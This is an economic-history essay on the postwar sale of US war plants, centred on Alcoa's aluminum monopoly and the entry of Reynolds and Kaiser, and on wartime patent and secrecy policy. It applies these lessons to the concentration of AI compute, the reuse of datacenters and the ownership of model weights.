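In August 1946 the War Assets Administration (WAA) told the small business committees of Congress who had received the war plants so far. It counted the country's 250 largest corporations as big business. By its figures, which Steinmeyer reports, those companies held 65 percent of manufacturing capacity before the war and ran 79 percent of the government's war plants, but received only 62 percent of the plants the WAA had disposed of by June 30.

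That December the New York Times learned of a secret count by a group of experts for the House Committee on Monopoly, which put the 250 big companies' share over the same period at 70.1 percent. Three days later a Times editorial sided with the WAA and called it "childish nonsense" to fear that these companies would get most of the surplus capacity. By either count, they had already acquired most of what the government had disposed of.

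### Two counts of the same sales

The two counts differ most on the largest plants. The experts counted eighteen disposals of plants that cost over $5 million, all to the big companies, while the WAA put the big companies' share of that class at 60.8 percent. But Steinmeyer mentions twenty-seven firms that bought or leased plants of that size in the first quarter of 1946 alone, so the experts' count must be incomplete, probably because it left out leases. Steinmeyer notes that the WAA sometimes treated a leased plant as a disposal and sometimes as unsold stock. Leaving out leases would raise the big companies' share if smaller firms leased more than they bought, as firms short of cash tend to do.

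The War Assets Administration's figures are not quite consistent. It reported that big business received 1.1 percent of plants costing under $100,000, and that this share rose with plant size to 60.8 percent in the largest class. No average of those classes can exceed 60.8 percent, but the agency's overall figure was 62 percent. It may have counted plants for the class shares and dollars for the overall share.

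The dispute matters less than it seemed from the headlines. Suppose the war plants made up 15 percent of industrial capacity after the war, as Kaplan expected, and the 250 companies held 65 percent of the rest.

| Big companies' share of the war plants | Their share of all capacity afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| 62% (the WAA's count) | 64.6% |
| 70.1% (the secret count) | 65.8% |
| 79% (every operator's share in the war) | 67.1% |

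The two counts give results only 1.2 percentage points apart, one above and one below the prewar 65 percent. The WAA's comparison with wartime operation showed that some plants had passed from big companies to smaller ones, but its comparison with prewar capacity showed that these transfers had barely changed who owned American industry. Steinmeyer concludes that by the end of 1946 the agency had "done well to hold the line at prewar figures".

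An average over all manufacturing is also a poor measure of competition in any one industry, because it combines sales that had opposite effects. Selling Geneva to U.S. Steel made the largest steelmaker larger, while the aluminum sales gave a monopolist two rivals.

### Alcoa's monopoly and the 1941 contract

The fullest account of the aluminum case is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950), in which Judge Knox of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had to decide whether to break up the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa. Alcoa was the only U.S. producer of new aluminum from 1909 to 1940. The patents on the two basic processes had expired by 1906, so other companies could legally enter the market. But a newcomer needed bauxite, the ore, and a great deal of cheap electricity, about 10 kilowatt-hours per pound of metal. It also had to compete with a company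 that kept adding capacity ahead of demand.

In 1941 the government needed far more aluminum for aircraft, and the Office of Production Management wanted half of the new capacity to go to companies other than Alcoa. Reynolds Metals, which made foil, had just started producing its own aluminum with a federal loan. According to American Affairs, the staff of the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) had a deal with Reynolds ready to sign when Jesse Jones, the head of the DPC's parent agency, took over. Jones spent a week in private talks with Alcoa's chairman, Arthur Davis, and began by asking him how aluminum was made.

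Jones came back with terms that favored Alcoa in almost every respect:

- Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of planned yearly capacity, and Reynolds would run only 100 million of it.
- If demand fell below 75 percent of Alcoa's capacity, the government's plants would have to cut output twice as much as Alcoa's own.
- Alcoa would set the price of the bauxite it sold to the government's plants.
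- Alcoa would keep 15 percent of the plants' net profit and pay the rest as rent, and the DPC would cover any loss.

Durr wrote a long memo against the deal and warned that it probably broke the antitrust laws. Harold Ickes called it "about the worst contract the government has ever signed". The contract Alcoa signed in August covered 340 million pounds. After the Truman Committee attacked it, a new version in December raised the total to 512 million and removed Alcoa's power to veto some of the DPC's decisions about bauxite and alumina, the refined oxide that smelters turn into aluminum.

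Alcoa built the plants well. Judge Knox found that it worked fast, charged nothing for the use of its patents and did not choose bad sites to handicap future rivals. Government agencies had chosen the sites, mostly based on where electricity was available.

### How the government got the plants back

The Justice Department sued Alcoa in 1937 and lost at trial. In March 1945 an appeals court, acting for the Supreme Court, which had too few eligible justices to hear the case, reversed the decision and held that Alcoa had illegally monopolized aluminum ingot. The court put off the remedy until it could see how the sale of the war plants had affected the industry.

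The government then owned nine smelters, with about twice Alcoa's 1947 capacity. Alcoa operated five of them and two large alumina plants under leases that ran until late 1947 or 1948. But the government could cancel the leases if output fell below 40 percent of capacity over six months, and output fell just below that level in the six months to July 31, 1945.

Symington, who was in charge of surplus policy, gave Alcoa notice on August 30. Steinmeyer thinks a testy meeting with Davis prompted it. The government offered Alcoa one-year leases to keep the plants running, but Alcoa refused and planned to leave by the end of October. Gordon Reed, a disposal program official, had consulted Alcoa and drawn up a settlement that suited the company better. Under it, Alcoa would have bought several of the plants, and the government would have advised the court to find no violation if Alcoa made no more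 than 75 percent of the country's aluminum.

In October Alcoa offered to lease Hurricane Creek in Arkansas, the country's largest alumina plant, on better terms than the government later got from Reynolds. The government turned the offer down after the Justice Department advised that it would strengthen Alcoa's monopoly. In other industries the WAA usually sold to whoever could pay soonest, but here the court's judgment gave officials a reason to accept less money.

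### The patent license

Hurricane Creek ran on local Arkansas ore, which held too much silica for the ordinary process, and Alcoa had patents on the extra step that made such ore usable. According to TIME, Alcoa's refusal to license those patents blocked the lease to Reynolds. Symington considered helping Reynolds with cheap rent, cheap power or a guarantee against losses, but Congress disliked subsidies. Another possible operator, American Smelting and Refining, dropped out after Alcoa would not let it see the plant's records.

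On January 6, 1946, Symington published a letter accusing Alcoa of breaking its promise to the Senate that its patents would not get in the way. Four days later Davis offered a free license. In return Alcoa would get free use of any improvements that Reynolds or another licensee made, and could pass them on to others. The Justice Department disliked these terms because Alcoa would get its rivals' improvements without having to share its own, but accepted them when Symington pressed for a settlement. Alcoa also got to buy a government smelter at Massena, New York, if it closed an older one nearby.

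Reynolds leased Hurricane Creek and the Jones Mills smelter for five years. Its rent for Jones Mills started at $535,000 a year and could reach $1.07 million, according to Time, or between 2 and 4 percent of the $29 million the smelter had cost. Henry Kaiser's company leased an alumina plant at Baton Rouge, the Mead smelter in Washington State and a rolling mill near it, then bought all three for $36 million in 1949. They had cost $90 million according to Time and $98 million according to the WAA's records. Some of the difference may be equipment for low-grade ore that the WAA took out of Baton Rouge before the sale.

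### Market shares before and after

| Company | Output, 1940 | Output, 1947 | Output, first nine months of 1949 | Capacity, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | 100% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 51% |
| Reynolds | 0 | 28.0% | 28.4% | 31% |
| Kaiser | 0 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 18% |

According to Time's *Aluminum*, Attorney General Tom Clark had told Congress that private companies could not compete with Alcoa using the DPC's plants, and that only breaking up Alcoa would bring real competition. Alcoa was not broken up, but within three years of leasing the plants, Reynolds and Kaiser had almost half the market.

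Companies that bought aluminum to make their own products benefited less. Reynolds and Kaiser used most of their aluminum in their own mills, and in 1949 Alcoa still supplied 82 percent of the new metal that the three companies sold to outside manufacturers.

Steinmeyer doubts that three sellers were much better than one, and points out that Alcoa was larger in 1950 than in 1945. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The aluminum industry of 1950 scored about 3,900, far below a monopoly's score but still more than twice the 1,800 at which the 2023 federal merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

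Steinmeyer also suspects that Alcoa got roughly what it had wanted, because it had been "slated for dissolution" and escaped. This overstates the danger it was in. Judge Learned Hand had written in 1945 that it was pointless for either the government or Alcoa to assume it knew whether the company would be broken up. In 1950 Knox refused to order a breakup, but required the shareholders who controlled both Alcoa and its Canadian sister company, Aluminium Limited, to give up one of them.

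A fourth American producer entered the industry in 1955, though Knox had seen no likelihood of one. *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1957), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how this happened. During the Korean War, the government offered aluminum companies fast tax write-offs and promised to buy, for five years, whatever metal they could not sell from their new smelters. Alcoa agreed to add 410 million pounds of yearly capacity, Reynolds 360 million and Kaiser about 456 million. Anaconda, a copper company, used the tax write-off to open a smelter in Montana and bought its alumina from Reynolds. If I add these figures to the 1950 capacities, Alcoa's share comes to between 41 and 44 percent, depending on whether the count includes old units it had restarted for the war.

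### Which steps the newcomers needed

The government first needed the right to cancel Alcoa's leases. Without it, Alcoa could have held the plants for two or three more years while serving the customers that Reynolds and Kaiser hoped to win. The court's judgment mattered just as much, because officials needed grounds to refuse Alcoa's higher bid.

Only Reynolds needed the patent license, because Kaiser's Baton Rouge plant used imported high-grade ore and a process whose patent had expired in 1903. But Kaiser bought 92 percent of its ore from Alcoa in its first three years. A newcomer can apparently survive while depending on its main rival for supplies, at least when a court is watching the rival.

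Both companies also needed cheap power. Knox estimated that a smelter could afford at most about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 4 cents per pound of aluminum, which sold for about 16 cents. Two of the government's smelters had paid around 0.65 cents per kilowatt-hour during the war. Four of the nine smelters, with about half the total capacity, found no buyer in the aluminum industry, largely because of their power costs.

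Low prices probably mattered too, though nobody tested higher ones. Knox thought the newcomers had paid "give-away" prices and that a company building the same plants from scratch could not have raised the money. Kaiser also got plants for every stage from alumina to rolled sheet, so it did not have to compete with Alcoa in selling raw metal.

### Whether wartime was the time to act

*Planning for Peace* (Cain and Neumann, 1981) is gloomier about the surplus sales as a whole, concluding that they did not reduce concentration, although Congress had wanted them to. Its sources include the Smaller War Plants Corporation's figures, a WAA study of plant disposal and concentration, and Warren Nutter's estimates of monopoly before the war. The paper also finds that war does not have to concentrate industry. It argues that a government that wants more competitors should pursue that aim when it builds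 the plants, and should expect to pay substantially more for it.

Their main finding fits the WAA's own figures, which show that big companies held about the same share as before the war. Aluminum is an exception, since the plant sales there did what Congress had asked, but it also supports their advice about timing. If the DPC had signed with Reynolds in June 1941 and given half of the new capacity to companies other than Alcoa, the country would have had competing producers when the war ended. Instead the government needed a court judgment, a lucky clause in a bad contract and a public quarrel over patents, and some plants stood idle in the meantime.

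The claim that acting earlier costs more is harder to judge from this case. An official at the Office of Production Management defended the Alcoa deal by saying, "Our job is to get the materials." The defense had some merit, since half of a 600-million-pound program would have been three times the capacity of the Alabama smelter that Reynolds had opened that May. But the Alcoa deal was slow too. American Affairs blames the wrangling over it for leaving less than a tenth of the new capacity ready by Pearl Harbor. The government could also have had Alcoa build the plants and other companies run them, as Jones's terms allowed for 100 million pounds.

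### Concentration in AI compute

No single company dominates AI as Alcoa dominated aluminum, but a few companies dominate each layer of the industry. The research firm Synergy estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had about 29 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These three shares give about 1,400 points on the index on which aluminum scored 3,900, and the many smaller providers add little. However, the figures cover all rented computing, and the market for large clusters of AI chips may differ considerably.

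The market for accelerator chips is much more concentrated. Nvidia took in about $190 billion from datacenter products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, while AMD's datacenter business took in under $17 billion in 2025. Both totals include equipment other than accelerators, and neither covers the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest ones, and a ranking by revenue would differ from one by users or test scores. New companies with enough money and chips have entered the market. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, was running a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis the next year, and in early 2025 it released a model that scored close to the best then available.

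### Whether a public sale could create a rival

In 1945 the government owned more aluminum capacity than Alcoa. It owns very little AI compute now, so selling it could not change the market much. After the postwar sales, Kaiser had 18 percent of aluminum capacity. The same share of the roughly $400 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta invested in 2025 alone would be about $72 billion of datacenters and chips. The government would have that much to sell only if an emergency made it one of the biggest buyers of AI compute.

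A smaller sale could still help a company that rents AI chips to others. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, grew into a large provider of this kind with private money. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. That dependence makes its position riskier than Kaiser's, because a big customer can build its own datacenters and leave. But CoreWeave's main supplier, Nvidia, is less of a threat than Alcoa was to Kaiser. Nvidia mostly sells chips and gains from having more customers, whereas Alcoa sold ore to Kaiser while competing with it in aluminum.

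In an ordinary auction, the largest cloud companies would probably buy most public clusters, and each sale would look harmless on its own. If Amazon, with 29 percent of the cloud market, bought a cluster equal to 1 percent of it, the concentration index would rise by 58 points. The 2023 guidelines presume harm only when a merger adds more than 100. Ten such sales would add 580 points and raise Amazon's share to 39 percent. So officials would have to judge all the sales together, which Clark failed to do with U.S. Steel's purchases in 1946.

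Cain and Neumann's advice would be cheaper to follow with AI compute than with aluminum, because a government could hand some of its clusters to smaller operators from the start. Suppose a less experienced operator took three months longer to get a $1 billion cluster running. If the chips lost their value evenly over five years, the delay would waste about $50 million, or 5 percent of the cost. In a war, the lost computing might matter far more than the money. The government would also choose its chips at the start. Ordering some of them from AMD, as at Lux, slightly reduces Nvidia's share of the chip market, which selling a cluster of Nvidia chips to a new owner does not.

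The emergency contract could also include terms the government had to fight for in 1945. It could let the state take back a cluster when use falls below a set level, and require the operator to license any of its software that the next owner would need to run the machines. But the contract could not give the government grounds to reject the highest bidder. Symington had a court ruling that Alcoa was an illegal monopoly, and no American court has ruled that about a cloud company's computing business. So Congress would have to write the limit on large buyers into the law authorizing the sale.

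## What happened to plants that had to change their use

Reynolds and Kaiser took over aluminum plants and went on making aluminum. Many other war plants had been built for products that few people wanted after 1945, such as bombers. *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (Jaworski and Yang, 2025) gives three estimates of how much of the wartime investment was useful in peacetime. The Smaller War Plants Corporation thought it might be three-quarters of the value of the new plants, but the agency wanted small firms to get the plants and so had a reason to call them useful. White put it at 15 percent, using the Defense Plant Corporation's information. The historian Paul Koistinen suggested a quarter to a third of the $26 billion total, or $6.5 to $8.7 billion.

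### Power, money, size and spare capacity

The magnesium works at Henderson, Nevada, went without a cheap power supply for more than three years, although it was about twenty miles from Hoover Dam. Meanwhile, the War Assets Administration (WAA) rented parts of the works to several tenants. In August 1947, according to the Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments, many of them had been there for some time without a written lease. A tenant with no written lease and no fixed power price has little reason to install expensive equipment.

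Upkeep had cost the government about $7 million by then. Shortly after the committee's hearings the site was almost breaking even, so the government could probably have avoided much of that expense. By January 1948 officials had finally taken steps to secure the power. Nevada later bought the plant, and the tenants took it over in the early 1950s.

At the Dodge-Chrysler engine plant in Chicago, the tenant's finances caused the delay. The WAA's first agreement with Preston Tucker's car company, in July 1946, required $1 million in deposits by October and $10 million in private financing by the following March. In September the WAA gave the company more time. The company made its first payment, $600,000, in June 1947, after the Senate committee had begun investigating. Of that, $200,000 was rent for the plant and tools since September, or about $21,000 a month. The plant had cost $200 million,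 or $170 million in Steinmeyer's account.

Tucker's company collapsed in 1949. Ford made aircraft engines in the plant during the Korean War, and part of the building later became a shopping center. The plant lost about three years of use because of the choice of tenant, but the building was still useful.

The Consolidated Vultee aircraft plant in San Diego was too big for any one peacetime business in the city, so the government sold it to four buyers. One was the San Diego Baseball Club, whose purchase Steinmeyer finds inexplicable. An aircraft plant is largely a set of big sheds, so several owners can share it, whereas dividing an integrated steelworks such as Geneva would have ruined it. Large open buildings also suited some unlikely tenants, such as the United Nations, which leased a former Sperry gyroscope factory at Lake Success, New York.

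The government's aviation gasoline plants lay mostly idle because the oil companies had enough refineries of their own. According to a trade journal, growing demand might eventually bring the idle units back into use, but not soon. Cheaper power or a richer buyer would not have restarted them in the meantime.

At some plants only the land was worth much. Iowa State received a $31 million shell-loading plant free, and Texas A&M paid $2 million for a plant that had cost $20 million. Steinmeyer writes that agricultural colleges mainly wanted the land, because the buildings on such sites were usually cheap and poorly built. Manufacturers generally preferred to build their own plants, and in 1946 they spent about ten times as much on new facilities as on used ones.

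### What a plant did for its county

Garin and Rothbaum (2025), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, measured how the war plants affected the places that got them. Such effects are usually hard to measure because companies build where they already expect growth. During the war, however, the military wanted new plants inland and away from crowded industrial centers. Companies would not pay for big plants there, so the government did, and its officers often took whatever suitable land came to their attention. Ford offered a former farm camp for boys as the site of the Willow Run bomber plant. General Lucius Clay, whose family came from Marietta, Georgia, backed the bomber plant built there.

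The two economists compared 90 counties that received new public plants worth at least $10 million with 1,400 other counties, allowing for differences in population. They left out the 100 counties with the most manufacturing jobs, where companies would have built anyway, and counties bordering those with new plants, where the effects might spill over. Before the war, the two groups had similar incomes, schooling and industry, and boys who lived in them in 1910 were doing about equally well by 1940. It is therefore reasonable to credit the plants with most of the later differences.

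By 1970, counties with war plants had about 30 percent more manufacturing jobs than comparable counties, 20 percent more people, and median family incomes 7 to 8 percent higher. Factory production workers earned about 10 percent more, while the gain for shop workers was only about a third as large. The number of factories did not rise much at first, so most of the early gain probably came from the war plant itself. Smaller plants, costing $1 million to $10 million, had no detectable effect.

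Garin and Rothbaum also checked whether the gains depended on continued military orders. Ordnance and ammunition plants mostly stayed in government hands and kept a military customer, while nearly all the others switched to civilian production. Manufacturing employment stayed higher in both groups of counties, and local men's earnings rose by similar amounts. Only the counties with civilian plants had large permanent gains in population. On average, then, counties kept the benefits of their plants after the plants stopped making wartime products. The average includes some plants that sat idle for years, and the study does not compare fast sales with slow ones.

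### Who gained

Men born in the plant counties between 1922 and 1940 earned about $1,200 a year (about 2.5 percent) more as adults than men born in the comparison counties, in 2020 dollars. This is an average over tax returns from 1969, 1974, 1979 and 1984. Sons of the poorest parents gained about $1,800, and sons of the richest gained nothing. Black men's earnings rose by 4 to 6 percent and white men's by 2 to 3 percent. Women's own earnings did not rise, because factories mostly excluded women after the war.

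The men seem to have gained from having good jobs nearby once they were adults. Boys who were very young when the plant opened did no better than those who were already teenagers, so a longer childhood near the plant made no difference. Men who moved away earned about the same as men who had moved away from other counties. The sons of poorer parents stayed in school a little longer, but the extra schooling explains less than half of the rise in earnings.

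For the nearly 1.2 million men in the sample, the extra earnings add up to about $29 billion over twenty years. The economists think the full gains to residents probably exceeded the $60 billion the government had invested, in 2020 dollars. The $29 billion omits the first two decades after the war, other generations and the neighboring counties, where men seem to have gained about as much. Adding the neighboring counties would raise the total to about $81 billion. But those earnings came about thirty years after the plants were built, and discounting them at 3 percent a year would cut their value in 1945 to about $32 billion. It is plausible that the gains exceeded the investment, but that conclusion depends on gains that nobody has measured directly.

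Earlier research was less encouraging. Joseph Cullen and Price Fishback found that places with more war contracts gained people but did not become richer per person. Taylor Jaworski studied wartime capital spending across the South and found no lasting growth in manufacturing. Both studies covered broader spending, much of which expanded existing plants, whereas Garin and Rothbaum looked at large new plants. When Garin and Rothbaum limited their sample to the South, they found effects much like those elsewhere. Evidence from Finland also supports their findings. After the war, Finland expanded its industry to pay reparations to the Soviet Union, and the regions that industrialized saw similar gains in growth and in children's later earnings.

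### Why the national gain was smaller

Jaworski and Yang estimated that a new war plant raised manufacturing productivity in its county by about 10 percent, which is consistent with Garin and Rothbaum's figure for factory pay. To estimate the national effect, they modeled almost every American county, allowing for migration and trade between counties, and compared outcomes with and without the plants' productivity gains. In the model, the plants made Americans 0.58 percent better off, and the publicly financed plants alone made them 0.50 percent better off.

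The local and national results are consistent for two reasons. First, most Americans did not work in a factory in a plant county. If such counties held a quarter of manufacturing, and manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, a 10 percent gain in their manufacturing output would raise national output by about 0.6 percent. Second, some of the local growth came at the expense of other places. A company that bought a cheap war plant in Kansas might otherwise have built a factory in Detroit. Garin and Rothbaum left Detroit and the other big manufacturing centers out of their comparison, so their estimates would not include such losses.

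A national gain of half a percent may still have been good value. If income rose by the same share, the gain was worth about $1.5 billion in 1950, and the new public plants had cost about $7 billion. But the estimate is fragile. Before Jaworski and Yang adjusted for prewar differences between the counties, the plants appeared to reduce productivity by about 20 percent.

The gain would have been an estimated 0.74 percent if the same number of plants had gone to the most populous counties. Spreading the plants out therefore probably reduced national output somewhat, while bringing better jobs to places that would not otherwise have had them.

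Garin and Rothbaum doubt that a similar program would do as much for local people now. Large plants that opened in the 1980s and 1990s brought jobs but did not raise average factory pay. The war plants hired many workers without much schooling, at a time when unions were strong and foreign competition was weak.

### Which parts of a datacenter last

A datacenter's parts age at very different speeds. The lives in this table are rough, typical figures.

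| Part | Useful life | What could prevent reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Indefinite | Permits or lease terms that allow only one use |
| Grid connection | Decades | The utility takes back power that nobody is using |
| Building | 20 to 40 years | Remote site, or halls that cannot take heavier racks |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 15 to 20 years | New racks that need far more power and cooling |
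| AI chips | About 4 to 6 years | Newer chips do the same work more cheaply |

The think tank IFP estimated that a datacenter built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip in 2024, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity added about 5 percent to that. IFP wrote off the building as fast as the chips. But if $12,000 of the $45,000 paid for the building, cooling and electrical equipment, and these last twenty years, they would still be worth $9,600 after four years. Even if the chips were worthless by then, the datacenter would keep about a fifth of the original $45,000. That share is toward the low end of the estimates for the war plants.

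The site could be worth much more than that, because a new power connection takes so long to get. IFP reports that a new transmission line takes ten years on average, long enough for two generations of chips to wear out. In Oregon, developers who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a datacenter found that the local power company would first have to do a long study of its lines, so they decided to build their own power supply. IFP also suggests building at coal power stations that are about to close, since they already have much of the equipment a large power user needs.

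Bitcoin mines are a recent example of reuse. Their machines can do almost nothing except mine bitcoin, but the sites have large power connections. In 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to convert some of its sites and host AI chips there for CoreWeave under twelve-year contracts. The conversion required removing the mining machines and installing new cooling and electrical equipment.

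An AI datacenter may need similar work to take its next set of chips. In 2025 Nvidia announced racks for 2027 that would draw about 600 kilowatts, several times as much as its Blackwell racks. An owner could put fewer of them in an old hall, but would probably still have to replace the pipes and power distribution.

The power supply can also outlast the need for the datacenter. Companies increasingly plan to build generators on site because grid connections are slow, and IFP notes that such projects usually take longer to pay for themselves than an AI datacenter stays useful. The owner can sell the electricity elsewhere if the site has a grid connection, but otherwise needs someone who wants to run computers there. A government paying for an emergency datacenter should therefore consider paying for a grid connection as well, even if it arrives after the emergency.

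### Other work for an AI cluster

Changing what a cluster does can be as simple as loading different software, if the new work suits the chips. The same machines can train an AI model and serve it to customers, and customers were still renting older chips in 2026. Ordinary cloud work such as websites and databases runs mostly on general-purpose processors, so an owner who wanted to offer it would have to replace most of the servers but could keep the building and its power supply.

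Location matters less for AI datacenters than it did for Geneva. Companies can train models wherever there is power, but they usually want to serve them close to their customers. Still, a datacenter 2,000 kilometers from its users adds about 20 milliseconds to each exchange over optical fiber, and a model often takes seconds to answer.

Scientists who use AI to predict the weather or the shapes of proteins can use an AI cluster much as a company would. But many traditional simulations, in physics for example, need more precise arithmetic than AI does, and some of the newest AI chips are much slower at high-precision arithmetic than the H100 from 2022. A public laboratory that expected to inherit an emergency cluster would want to influence which chips the government bought.

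No government has yet handed an emergency AI cluster to scientists, so the nearest evidence comes from retired supercomputers. After the University of Texas shut down its Ranger supercomputer in 2013, universities in southern Africa set up parts of it as smaller systems. A cluster is easier to divide among several owners than the San Diego aircraft plant was, because each rack is a usable machine by itself, but every new owner needs power, cooling and staff. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a supercomputer from a weather and climate research center in Wyoming, for about $480,000, at most a few percent of its original cost. The buyer had to remove it, and its cooling system had begun to leak.

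### Jobs at a datacenter

A datacenter offers few of the jobs that helped men in the war-plant counties. In 2024 Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that a typical datacenter of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, though up to 1,500 people may help build it. At that rate, a datacenter the size of the Chicago engine plant, about 6.4 million square feet, would employ around 1,300 full-time workers.

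In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn promised to build a $10 billion screen factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and create 13,000 jobs. Local governments paid for land, roads and water supply, but Foxconn built only a small part of what it had promised. Microsoft later bought much of the land for AI datacenters. In 2025 it expected the first two to cost more than $7 billion and create about 800 permanent jobs. The Geneva steelworks cost roughly $4 billion in 2025 money and was meant to employ about 5,000 people, more than ten times as many jobs per dollar as the datacenters.

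A county with a datacenter is likely to gain more from taxes than from wages. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of datacenters, gets much of its revenue by taxing the computers inside them. Counties cannot tax federal property, so if the federal government kept an emergency cluster, the county around it would get the few permanent jobs and little else. Selling the cluster to a private company could bring in tax revenue every year.

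## Who ends up with the model weights

A government that hands over model weights can keep a copy, which was not possible with the Geneva steelworks when the government sold the plant to U.S. Steel. Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, has 400 billion weights, according to the Department of Energy (2026). At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one storage drive and takes about eleven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

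Because model weights can be copied, the state could license one model to three new competitors without taking it from the company that trained it, while Reynolds and Kaiser could get their aluminum plants only after Alcoa lost them. But nobody can undo a public release of the weights, because the people who downloaded the file still have it.

Wartime knowledge is a closer precedent for model weights than wartime plants are. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The United States still had all its drawings, but the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949, sooner than it could have without help.

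### What else a training project leaves behind

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run and adapt it. Training a successor also takes data, code and experienced people, which may be spread across different organizations.

| Item | What its holder can do with it | What mainly protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, or adapt it with further training | Secrecy; copyright may not cover numbers that a machine produced |
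| Training data | Train again, or check what the model learned from | Contracts, copyright, classification |
| Code | Train and run models efficiently | Copyright and secrecy |
| Staff know-how | Choose what to try, and rescue a failing run | Nondisclosure agreements, though staff can change jobs |

If a state took only a company's model weights, it would have a working model that slowly went out of date. The company would still have its code and engineers, and could probably train a similar model again if it had the chips and data.

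### The two wartime patent clauses

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to work on radar, rockets, medicine and, at first, the atomic bomb. Its predecessor began in 1940 with a contract that let the government alone decide who would get the patents. Several companies refused to sign. They were to put their best people on the government's problems at cost, often in their own line of business, and the government could then have licensed the patents to their competitors but not to them.

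The agency settled on two clauses:

- **The long form** gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention. The government got a free, irrevocable license, but only for military and national defense purposes. If the contractor did not file for a patent, the government could.
- **The short form** presumed that the government would own the invention. The agency used it where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff, as at the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and for medical research.

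Contracts for atomic research started on the long form. The agency moved them to the short form once a weapon looked possible.

According to Kreeger, in *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research*, OSRD required full assignment of patents in about a third of its contracts, which accounted for two-thirds of its spending. Nearly all the industrial companies kept their patents. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred Wave of Innovation Lasted Through 1970s* (2023) reports that about 2,200 OSRD contracts produced 7,900 inventions and over 3,100 patents.

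The armed services were more generous to contractors. Of the more than half a billion dollars' worth of research contracts the War Department signed in fiscal years 1940 to 1945, Kreeger found only 37 that gave the government full title. The Navy signed about 2,350 contracts, and apparently none of them gave the government full title.

The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) went further than either. If a company did research at its own expense while running a government plant, the government got a free license "running with the plant", so the next operator could use the improvements. A similar clause for an AI cluster could cover the software its operator writes to keep thousands of chips working together. Without the clause, a new owner would have to buy or rewrite that software.

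In a May 1947 report, the Attorney General recommended that the government own or control all technology it paid for. Kreeger, who had edited the report, pointed out that private companies that sponsor research usually get the patents or an exclusive license, so the government was accepting less than a private customer would. Government ownership at the time amounted to public release, because agencies generally let anyone use their patents.

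Defenders of the long form replied that companies would turn down the work without patent rights. But the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to take title to inventions it financed, and companies worked for it anyway. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactor program, had dealt with both agencies that took title and agencies that did not. According to the introduction to the U.S. Senate's *Patent Policies of Government Departments and Agencies, 1960* (1960), his testimony had "effectively laid these arguments to rest".

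Reactor companies gave up little by signing in the 1950s, because few buyers other than governments wanted reactors. The companies that balked in 1940 had commercial products in the same field, as today's AI companies do. AI companies would therefore probably hold out for something like the long form, unless the emergency left them short of chips that only the government could supply.

### Atomic secrecy

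Patents limit who may use published knowledge, but for atomic energy, Congress also controlled who could learn it. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the Manhattan Project's comprehensive wartime controls under the new Atomic Energy Commission.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power. Data stayed in the category until the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national defense. Such data was therefore secret by default, even if it came from a private scientist who had never worked for the government. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material, and it ended existing ones and compensated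 their owners.

The Act's purposes included spreading scientific information to encourage progress, and the commission declassified material in stages. But the controls kept companies from developing nuclear power, and in 1954 Congress rewrote the law to let them own reactors and see some of the secret data. Fuchs passed on the bomb design before the Act existed, so his case is evidence about the Army's wartime security but not much evidence about the Act's.

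Parts of the system remain in force. Under the U.S. Code, officials can remove information about other countries' atomic programs from the restricted category and later put it back, though this helps only if the information has not spread in the meantime.

Gross explains that since the Second World War, the Patent Office has also had the power to order firms and inventors to keep their inventions secret, even when the government did not fund the work. It issued such orders on more than 11,000 patent applications during the war and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. But the power covers only people who apply for patents, and a company that keeps its model weights as a trade secret has no reason to apply.

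### Who owns a model made with public money

The government does not automatically get rights to what others produce on its machines. Companies that pay the full cost of time on a national laboratory's equipment can generally keep their data private and own their inventions. A company that trains a model on a machine such as Lux, in hours it has fully paid for, would probably own the weights.

If a federal contract pays for the training, separate rules apply to patents and to data. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 covers patents and lets contractors keep title to inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a free license for its own use and "march-in" rights, which let it force the owner to license the invention to others if, for example, the owner is not putting it to use or public health requires it. No agency used march-in rights in the Act's first forty years.

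Federal patent rules for contractors' inventions probably do not cover model weights. *Subpart 27.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines an invention as something that is or may be patentable, or that plant variety law protects. A new training method might qualify, but a list of 400 billion weights probably would not. March-in rights would let another company use the patented method, but would not give that company the weights.

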